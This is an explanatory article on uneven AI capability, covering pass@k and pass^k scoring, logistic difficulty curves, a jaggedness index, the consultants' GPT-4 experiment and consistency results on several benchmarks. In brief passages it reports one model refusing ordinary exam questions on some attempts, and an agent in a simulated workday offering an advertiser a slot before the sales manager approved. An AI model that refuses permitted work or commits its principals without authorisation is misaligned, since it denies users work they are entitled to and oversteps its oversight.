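# Uneven capability in AI systems near human level, and whether capability is graded or binary

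## Tasks, attempts and success rates

An AI system's capability is what it can do when given a problem, and researchers mostly measure it by setting many problems and counting the successes. The systems of 2026 succeed at some tasks that almost no person can do and fail at some that almost anyone can do. This unevenness makes it harder to say whether capability is a matter of degree, so that a system does a thing fairly well or most of the time, or all or nothing, so that it either can do the thing or can't. The answer depends largely on what researchers count.

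In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he guessed that the highest possible count grows only barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements that do better. Will Sawin of Princeton put the gain at roughly one percent more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. This is a small but steady gain of the kind the conjecture ruled out. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues wrote a shorter version. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem.

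Later that year, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

These two results come from different models, so they don't by themselves show one system that is strong and weak at once. GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, comes closer. A mathematician at the University of Michigan found that it too could disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports, and the same model missed about 15% of the elementary questions in the exam with the mugs. (That figure overstates how often it fails at easy things in general, because the exam's makers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong,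 and GPT-5.5 was one of the models they used for this.)

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the common word for this pattern, "jagged". A jagged system can't match people at every task, so "near human level" more usefully means that its capability profile, its success rates listed task by task instead of averaged into one score, is above the human profile on some tasks and below it on others. The two averages could then be equal even if the system and people had different success rates on every task. The people in the comparison also change from task to task. Specialists had failed to resolve the unit distance problem for nearly 80 years, whereas the mug task requires no training. The human profile is also uneven. The people who tried the questions in the mug exam did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found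 counting objects among the easiest tasks.

### What counts as a success

A task is a kind of work, such as counting objects. An item is one instance of a task, such as a particular picture of mugs and a question about it. An attempt is one independent run of a system on one item. A grader marks each attempt as either a success or a failure.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents (systems that act through software tools) as customer-service staff for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. An attempt scored 1 if the company's database ended up in the one correct state and the customer had received the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. An agent that returned the right water bottle but exchanged the wrong chair got the same 0 as an agent that did nothing. This kind of scoring makes each attempt binary, so any differences of degree in capability have to show up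 in the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

Success rates can fall strictly between 0 and 1 because language models choose each next piece of text partly at random, so runs of the same item differ. In the customer-service test, the request and the database stayed the same across runs, and all the variation came from the wording that the agent and the simulated customer produced.

Models have a success rate even on the unit distance problem. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing. Understanding AI notes that the internal model solved it only half of the time at the largest allowance of text for reasoning. The model can therefore disprove the conjecture, but the 50% success rate applies only to that allowance.

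### At least once, or every time

There are two standard ways to turn repeated attempts into a score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* do. If an item has success rate *p* and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal *p*. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless *p* is exactly 0 or 1, in which case neither changes. The score for a set of items is the average of the scores for the individual items.

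*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick out one working program from many broken ones. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent that succeeds in only one run out of eight fails seven customers.

Nobody knows *p* itself, so both have to be estimated from *c* successes in *n* attempts, and the obvious method of putting *c/n* into the formulas goes wrong. Take an item with a true success rate of one half and make two attempts at it. The true pass@2 is 0.75. The attempts give *c/n* = 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the formula turns these into 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. (For pass^2 the error runs the other way, 0.375 in place of 0.25.) The unbiased estimates instead count the ways of drawing *k* attempts from the *n* that somebody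 actually made:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

All of this requires attempts to be independent draws from the same system on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that count the test cases run on a single program as *n*. Those cases all test one attempt, so they provide no information about how a second attempt would turn out.

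### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A always solves eight of ten items and never solves the other two, while system B solves each item 80% of the time. A benchmark that reports average accuracy gives both 80%.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 (all four attempts succeed) | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| pass@4 (at least one of four succeeds) | 0.80 | 0.998 |
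| pass^4 divided by average | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Average of (2*p* − 1)² | 1.00 | 0.36 |

A's score doesn't change with repeated attempts, because it either always or never succeeds on each item. B's changes a lot. With a success rate of 0.8 on each item and independent attempts, its chance of succeeding on all four attempts is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and its chance of succeeding at least once in four is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998.

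The last two rows show attempts to measure this difference directly. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by average success, so that 1 means full consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate (2*p* − 1)² for each item, which is 1 when the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They object that plain accuracy can't separate predictable failure on particular items from random failure at the same rate, as this example shows. But their measure has to be read alongside accuracy, because a system that failed at everything would also score 1.

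Retrying does not help system A, but a user who learns which two items it fails can send those to a person and trust it with the rest. System B will almost certainly produce a right answer within four tries, so it works very well if the answers can be checked. If they can't, a user can take the majority of three answers, which is right just under 90% of the time. When B runs unattended, it fails at least one of four attempts more often than not.

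Among all systems with a given average success rate, an A-like system has the highest possible pass^k and a B-like system the lowest, so every real system falls somewhere between them. In the retail half of the 2024 customer-service test, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on average. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it were like A and about 2% if it were like B. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. The strongest model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%, which puts the limits for its pass^3 at 40% and 73.8%. No model tested reached a pass^3 of 60%, and Kimi-K3, like GPT-4o, fell between its two limits.

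### A curve that can become a step

So far difficulty hasn't come in. The usual way to bring it in is to put the system's ability and the item's difficulty on one scale and let the success rate depend on the gap between them:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

This is the logistic curve. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is one half. *P* falls toward 0 as items get harder and rises toward 1 as they get easier. The slope, *a*, sets how fast *P* changes with difficulty.

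| Ability minus difficulty | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| *a* = 5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| *a* = 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Success falls from 90% to 10% over a range of difficulty about 4.4/*a* units wide. At a slope of 1, this range is wide, and within it the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. At a slope of 50, it is less than a tenth of a unit. As *a* grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, and the system always succeeds at tasks easier than its ability level and always fails at harder ones.

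Graded and binary capability are therefore two ends of one family of curves. System A behaves like a very steep curve whose step falls between its eighth and ninth items in order of difficulty. System B behaves like a curve with any moderate slope, tested on ten equally difficult items that are all a little below its ability. Because one formula covers both cases, researchers can measure how steep the curve is instead of asking whether capability is graded or binary. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, fitted a version of the curve with a separate difficulty and slope for each question, and used it to choose which questions to publish.

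The formula assumes that each item has one difficulty. If deduction is harder than counting for people but easier for models, no single ordering by difficulty fits both.

### Many steps in a row

A sharp threshold can also appear when the underlying ability changes gradually. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step has an independent probability *p* of being correct, and one wrong step ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

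| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the right-hand column, as success per step rises from 95% to 99.9%, success on the hundred-step job rises from under 1% to 90%. Somebody who saw only the results of long jobs would probably say that the ability had suddenly arrived, when the system had become only slightly more reliable at steps it could usually do already.

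How sudden this looks depends partly on the axis. Going from 95% to 99.9% cuts the error rate fifty-fold, so the same column rises far more gently when plotted against the logarithm of the error rate.

Pass^k uses the same arithmetic, with repeated attempts in place of steps, so small differences between models grow when every attempt has to succeed. On the mug exam, two current models were 6.6 points apart on single tries and 29.4 points apart when all of 16 tries had to be right. The formula is only a baseline, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent that notices a mistake and repairs it will do better than *pⁿ*.

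### Four questions under one name

"Is capability graded or binary?" can mean at least four things:

- For a single item under repeated attempts: does the success rate sit near 0 or 1, as with A, or in between, as with B?
- Across a range of difficulty: as items get harder, does success fall off gradually or drop at some point?
- For a skill during training: does it improve little by little as a model grows or trains longer, or does it appear all at once?
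- For a whole system: is general intelligence something a system has more or less of, or a line that it crosses?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A system might solve nine of ten easy items, five of ten medium ones and one of ten hard ones, and get the same result on each item at every attempt. Each item is then binary, yet success declines smoothly with difficulty. Similarly, a system in training can improve gradually at each step of the hundred-step job while going from almost never finishing the job to almost always finishing it. A model that can disprove an Erdős conjecture half the time but miscounts mugs has crossed some lines and not others, and we can't tell from success rates alone whether any one of them deserves to be called *the* line.

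## How uneven capability was found and how it is measured

Researchers noticed uneven capability long before language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks and still struggle with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took less computation than low-level perception, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also cites GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Computers had done arithmetic well for decades, so this weakness was new, and Moravec's division between reasoning and perception doesn't explain it.

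### The consultants' experiment

The word "jagged" entered the field through an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an irregular frontier, where AI may help with one task and do damage on another that looks equally hard to a professional. The working paper came out in 2023 and the final version in March 2026. Both use GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, so the results are a poor guide to where current models fail.

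In the experiment, 758 consultants first did a task unaided, then a similar task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. For 385 of them, the job was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and complete 18 parts of the work, such as listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes with details that changed the answer. The designers built this case so that GPT-4, given the instructions, data and interviews, would reach the wrong conclusion.

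| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, scale of 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of the 18 pieces completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last piece | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument, scale of 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

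On the shoe task, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work. On the brand case, it lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups. The abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is nearer 23%. The group given prompting advice did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

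The last row is the most worrying. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when those recommendations were wrong. A manager reading them would have had little reason to suspect that the task was outside the frontier.

The experiment can't show how often this happens, because it had only one job on each side of the frontier, and the designers tested both beforehand to make sure they fell on the intended side. It also measured people working with a model, so the 71% and 60% depend on how much the consultants trusted GPT-4 as well as on what GPT-4 could do. The idea of a frontier treats every task as either inside or outside, but the experiment doesn't test whether capability falls abruptly or gradually between the two jobs.

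### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to replace the picture with a measurement. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ* (the typical distance of a person's score from that average). The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails people. They then clip it, so that anything beyond a limit *C*, for example 3, counts as *C*. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values over all *N* tasks:

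$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad z_i'=\max(-C,\min(C,z_i)),\qquad J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i'-\bar z')^2}$$

The conversion puts a maths mark and a puzzle percentage on the same scale. Clipping prevents one very large value, such as a calculator's lead over people at multiplication, from outweighing all the others.

The two tasks in their worked example are AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

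| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (human average 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20, so *z* = +1.99 | 14.25, so *z* = +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (human average 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8 points) | 41%, so *z* = −1.02 | 75%, so *z* = +0.47 |
| Average *z* | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values, which is about 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tasks and also more even, because it gained about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.3 on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues use these two tests to illustrate the method and don't endorse them as the right ones.

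### The puzzles since then

Models have improved very quickly on this family of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, now holds its competitions on two harder successors, one of which, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the coloured grids. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its hidden puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the December 2026 results, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). These entries run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an openly available model and four graphics cards.

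ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to work out both by acting. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The same model could disprove the Erdős conjecture when a mathematician gave it a hint. By September 2026, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

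That 62.7% depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a second set-up that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations for reuse, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a special set-up.

OpenAI had found the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, but did badly at the games. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are again keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's set-up.

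So much of what looked like a deep weakness in these models came from how testers ran them. It is debatable which score belongs in a capability profile. The second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with people, because a person playing such a game remembers what she was thinking two moves ago. But the standard set-up is the same for every company's models, and its result is closer to what users will get if they build something without memory. Morris and colleagues define *J* by comparing a model without tools to a person without tools, and they acknowledge that measuring whole systems could give a different profile.

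### How much the index depends on its ingredients

A system that answered every question correctly on both tests in the worked example would still count as jagged, with a *J* of 0.47. Full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. The 0.47 therefore comes from how human scores are distributed on the two tests, not from any unevenness in the system's results. A system that got every question wrong would have a *J* of 0.52 for a similar reason.

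People are also uneven. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with a group average, which has a *J* of zero by construction, but no individual is the group average. If human scores on two tests follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, the average person's *J* is

$$\sqrt{(1-r)/\pi}$$

This comes to 0.56 if the two abilities are unrelated and 0.40 if the correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro and about one in 400 as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On these two tests, then, the older model has a profile that is very rare in a person and the newer one a profile that is merely unusual. (This treats both tests as if the same population had sat them, which isn't true.)

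The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Suppose somebody measured Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine mathematics tests, all with the same result of +1.99, and on the one puzzle test. Its *J* would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's figure on the original pair of tests, even though the model hadn't changed. Anyone choosing tasks has to decide how finely to divide mathematics and seeing, and there is no neutral way to do that.

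*J* also depends on which people the models are compared with. In mathematics, the example compares them with people who sat the AIME, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, but in puzzle-solving it compares them with a general average. Most adults would solve few AIME questions or none, so both models would probably score more than three standard deviations above the average adult in mathematics. Clipping would then set both scores to exactly 3, and *J* would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. Changing the clipping limit would also change *J*. Morris and colleagues mention 2.3, the 99th percentile of people, as one option, which would lower the perfect system's *J* from 0.47 to 0.36.

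A system two standard deviations below people at every task has a *J* of zero, and so does a system two standard deviations above them at every task. *J* therefore doesn't measure quality, and it has to be reported with the average *z*. *J* also uses a single score per task, so it can't distinguish between the earlier systems A and B, which had the same average.

These choices affect whether unevenness appears to be growing or shrinking. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. The two Gemini models seem to show the opposite. But Gemini 3 Pro already scores 14.25 out of 15 on AIME, so it can gain only another 0.2 standard deviations there, even if it becomes able to prove open conjectures. On a fixed set of tests with a maximum score,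 *J* tends to fall once the strong scores reach the maximum and the weak ones catch up. The gap Coey describes can therefore grow while *J* falls, and I'd trust *J* mainly for comparing models on the same broad set of tests, with no scores close to the maximum.

### Why an average score misleads

Most benchmarks report an average over tasks, and an organisation that uses the system has its own mix of tasks. Let *b* be a task's share of the benchmark, *u* its share of the organisation's work, and *e* the system's error rate on it. The benchmark error is the sum of *b* × *e* and the error at work is the sum of *u* × *e*, so the two differ by

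$$\text{error at work}-\text{benchmark error}=\sum_i (u_i-b_i)\,e_i$$

If the error rate is the same on every task, the difference is zero whatever mix of tasks the organisation has, because both sets of shares add up to 1. An average misleads only when capability is uneven and the two task mixes differ.

Take an invented benchmark that gives four tasks equal weight, and an insurer that mostly needs the system to count damaged items in photographs.

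| Task | Error rate | Benchmark share | Insurer's share | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 2% | 25% | 10% | −0.3 points |
| Summarising reports | 4% | 25% | 20% | −0.2 points |
| Reading tables | 10% | 25% | 20% | −0.5 points |
| Counting in photographs | 24% | 25% | 50% | +6.0 points |
| Total | | | | +5.0 points |

The benchmark error rate is 10% and the insurer's is 15%. A law firm that used the same system for letters 50% of the time, reports 40% and tables 10% would see an error rate of 3.6%. If the developer halved the counting errors, the benchmark error rate would fall by 3 percentage points and the insurer's by 6, but the law firm's would not change.

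In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) builds a theory around this gap. He pictures what a model knows as pylons under a bridge. The model has to interpolate between pylons, and its average error grows with the length of the span. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average over spans is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The formula above gives the same difference, with span length standing in for error: (0.2 − 0.5) × 2 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 8 = 1.8.

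Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halve both averages, but the walker's average would still be 36% higher than the engineer's. Gans shows that when the pylons stand at random places, the experienced error is twice the benchmark error. An organisation that relies on the benchmark can then adopt a system that makes its workers worse off.

The bridge example may overstate how often users meet the system's weaknesses. It spreads their tasks evenly along the whole length, so the badly covered stretches automatically get the most traffic. Real use may well favour tasks the system handles well, as at the law firm, because people write many letters, developers have many letters to train on, and users learn to avoid what fails. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a revision of the same paper, therefore makes the result conditional: the loss at work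 exceeds the benchmark loss when an organisation mostly uses the system for what it handles worst. More precisely, the result depends on how the organisation's mix of tasks compares with the benchmark's. An organisation with 60% of its work in the weakest task would still have a lower loss than a benchmark that gave that task 80%, if the rest of both mixes were alike.

The calculation also assumes that the error rate on a task is the same in the benchmark as at work. An insurer's photographs may be darker and more cluttered than the benchmark's, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Still, Gans sensibly concludes that providers should publish results by category so that organisations can apply their own weights.

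Results by category would also let an organisation divide work between AI systems and people. Coey gives a simple model in which output is the product of the quality achieved on each task. If an AI system achieves 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3 on three tasks, and a person achieves 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the system alone produces 0.29 and the person alone 0.58. Giving each task to whichever does it better produces 0.88. This works only if the tasks can be done separately. In the brand case, the consultants had to find the right answer and argue for it in one piece of work, and GPT-4 improved their arguments but made their answers worse.

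## Whether a system that can do a task does it every time

Suppose system A always solves the same eight items in ten, while system B solves every item four times in five. Both average 80%, so only repeated attempts at the same item can tell them apart. The best current model is almost exactly like A on short, easy questions, but about halfway between A and B on jobs with many steps.

### Easy questions, six attempts each

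The clearest evidence comes from the exam with the coffee mugs, because its questions are short and the models answer them without tools. Kelly and colleagues started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media, worked out which skills they involved, and wrote new questions for those skills. They then wrote variants of each question, renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the picture while keeping the skill and the logic the same. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image. In one family, the model has to name the colours of the second letters in one picture, the third letters in another, the vowels in another and the second consonants in the last.

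Four people tried the original question of each family with pen and paper. They got 90.8% right and typically needed about a minute. Their score is slightly inflated because Kelly and colleagues kept only families whose original question at least three of the four people solved. Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on a single try. The people answered each question only once, so there is no human figure for consistency.

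Each model made six attempts at each question. The exam's main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the main score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last with 18.6%.

A family score can't distinguish A from B, because one question can ruin it whether the model always fails that question or only sometimes does. The scores for single questions can, because pass@4 and pass^4 are equal for a system like A and differ as much as possible for one like B. The last column gives this maximum difference for a model with the same average.

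| Model | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 | Gap (points) | Gap if like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 15.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0 | 76.8 |

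At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly binary, solving almost every question on either all six attempts or none. It failed 73 of its 3,264 attempts. The only breakdown that fits that number and its other scores is 530 questions solved every time, 11 never solved, and three with mixed results. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had mixed results on between 169 and 253 questions.

Part of this difference comes from accuracy alone, because a model that is right 98% of the time has little room to vary. The last column adjusts for this by giving each gap as a share of the widest gap possible at that model's accuracy. The share is about 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 40% for Flash-Lite, so even Flash-Lite is somewhat closer to A than to B. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from questions a model never solved and half from questions it solved only sometimes.

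At low reasoning effort (about 14 tokens, or pieces of text, per answer instead of 204), GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 stays at 97.9%, but its pass^4 drops to 90.7%. The extra reasoning therefore mainly makes the model more consistent on questions it could already solve sometimes, and adds almost no new ones. Most of the gain is on text and symbols. With more reasoning, the model's family score rises from 57.2% to 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 83.7% to 90.2% on vision questions. Gemini 4 Neon, by contrast, does about equally well at both settings.

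Some failures have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The weakest models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

The marking also makes results look more binary than the answers are. Kelly and colleagues had another model examine one wrong answer for each question that each model had failed. Of these answers, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element.

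### Four versions of one question

A model that never solves a particular question may still have the skill it tests. A model that couldn't count objects should fail all four counting questions in a family. But in most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on exactly one question and solved the other three on every attempt. The correlation between results within a family is between 0.09 and 0.20 for these models. It would be 1 if a model always passed or failed all four questions together, and 0 if one result gave no information about the others. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score is 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have if its failures were independent from question to question.

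Chance alone doesn't explain the failures either, because different models tend to fail the same question. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average. It would have accounted for 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, on 78 of 108 attempts. The other three questions had 11 failures in 324 attempts.

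So the difficulty seems to lie in details of the particular question, such as one object partly hiding another. A model may count the objects in nearly every picture correctly every time and get a few pictures wrong every time. "Can this model count objects?" then has no yes-or-no answer, even though the model's results on each picture are all or nothing.

Another possible explanation for shared failures is that the answer key is wrong. Kelly and colleagues had a model from another company check the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly defensible. But most of those wrong answers came from weaker models, so faulty or ambiguous questions could make up a larger share of the 11 that GPT-6.2 Astra never solved.

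Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability, because the top 12 solve 99.3% to 100% of families at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a family counts as solved if any one of 16 answers is right. A model that always failed three of the four questions in each family and always solved the other would score 100%. The low correlation within families supports their conclusion much better.

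### How the choice of questions affects the result

Different kinds of question are hard for people and for models. Across 19 kinds, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy is −0.64, where −1 would mean opposite orders. People answered 76% of the mathematical and rule-following questions and 84% of the vision questions correctly, while the models scored 98% and 83%. The human figures cover all 315 questions the writers drafted, but the model figures cover only the 136 that were kept, so only how the kinds rank can be compared. Among those 136, questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models, which scored 89% on them and 93% on questions that one person missed.

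A more serious objection is that the writers selected exam questions that models had failed. They tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. This filtering overstates how often models fail at easy things. It could also exaggerate the contrast between people and models, because the writers selected first for model failure and then for human success.

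Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so nobody chose the questions to catch those models in particular. This only partly answers the objection, since new models tend to share the weaknesses of old ones.

The filter probably makes capability look more graded than it is. It removed every question that all the trial models solved on every attempt, and those questions are also binary, since their success rates are at or near 1. On a fair sample of easy questions, even more of the results would probably be all or nothing.

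### Longer jobs

Agents that work through many steps give a different picture. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five attempts at every item. They used the simulated airline from the customer-service test and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant jobs that involve web browsing and handling files. For the airline they kept only 26 of the 50 items, because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24. (An item with a wrong answer key can make an agent look perfectly consistent, since nobody ever passes it.)

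Their consistency measure, the (2*p* − 1)² from earlier, comes from the variance of a single attempt, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an item with success rate *p* and can't exceed 1/4. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1/4}=(2p-1)^2,$$

which they average over all items. It has an intuitive meaning: two attempts at the same item agree with probability ½(1 + (2*p* − 1)²), so a score of 0.5 means that they agree three times in four. With only five attempts, the measure runs a little high, and a true coin flip averages 0.2 instead of 0.

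Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all 15 models, and newer models didn't reliably improve on it in both tests. Agents mostly took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but a weak model can also be consistent by failing every time.

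They also expected results to be most erratic on items of medium difficulty, as the logistic curve implies. Instead, consistency usually rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of difficulty. This is compatible with the curve, because the three levels may cover only part of it. If a model solves more than half of the items even at the hardest level, it may be on the part where results get more erratic as items get harder. A weak model may be on the other side, where it fails more consistently as items get harder.

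*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on whole working days. The agent has a job in a simulated organisation where other language models play its colleagues, and it receives requests by mail, chat and calendar. The benchmark has 100 such days across 60 occupations, with 566 checks in total, and a day counts as a success only if the agent passes every one of its checks. The work itself is easy, but it is hard to know what the agent may decide, promise or reveal.

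On one of these days, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra tried this day three times. It passed all 12 checks once. The other two times, it rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know, but it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed.

Over the 94 days with three graded attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once on 84.0% and every time on 50.0%. The table compares it with some of the others. The last column is kappa, a standard measure of agreement, which is about 0 if an agent has the same success rate on every day, like B, and 1 if its attempts on each day either all succeed or all fail, like A.

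| Agent and effort | Always | Sometimes | Never | Average of (2*p* − 1)² | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 50.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 40.2% | 29.3% | 30.4% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 36.0% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 24.0% | 47.0% | 29.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3.1, highest | 8.1% | 19.2% | 72.7% | 0.74 | 0.56 |

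Kimi K3.1 has the best consistency score in the table because it fails nearly three-quarters of the days on every attempt, so calling smaller models more consistent can be misleading.

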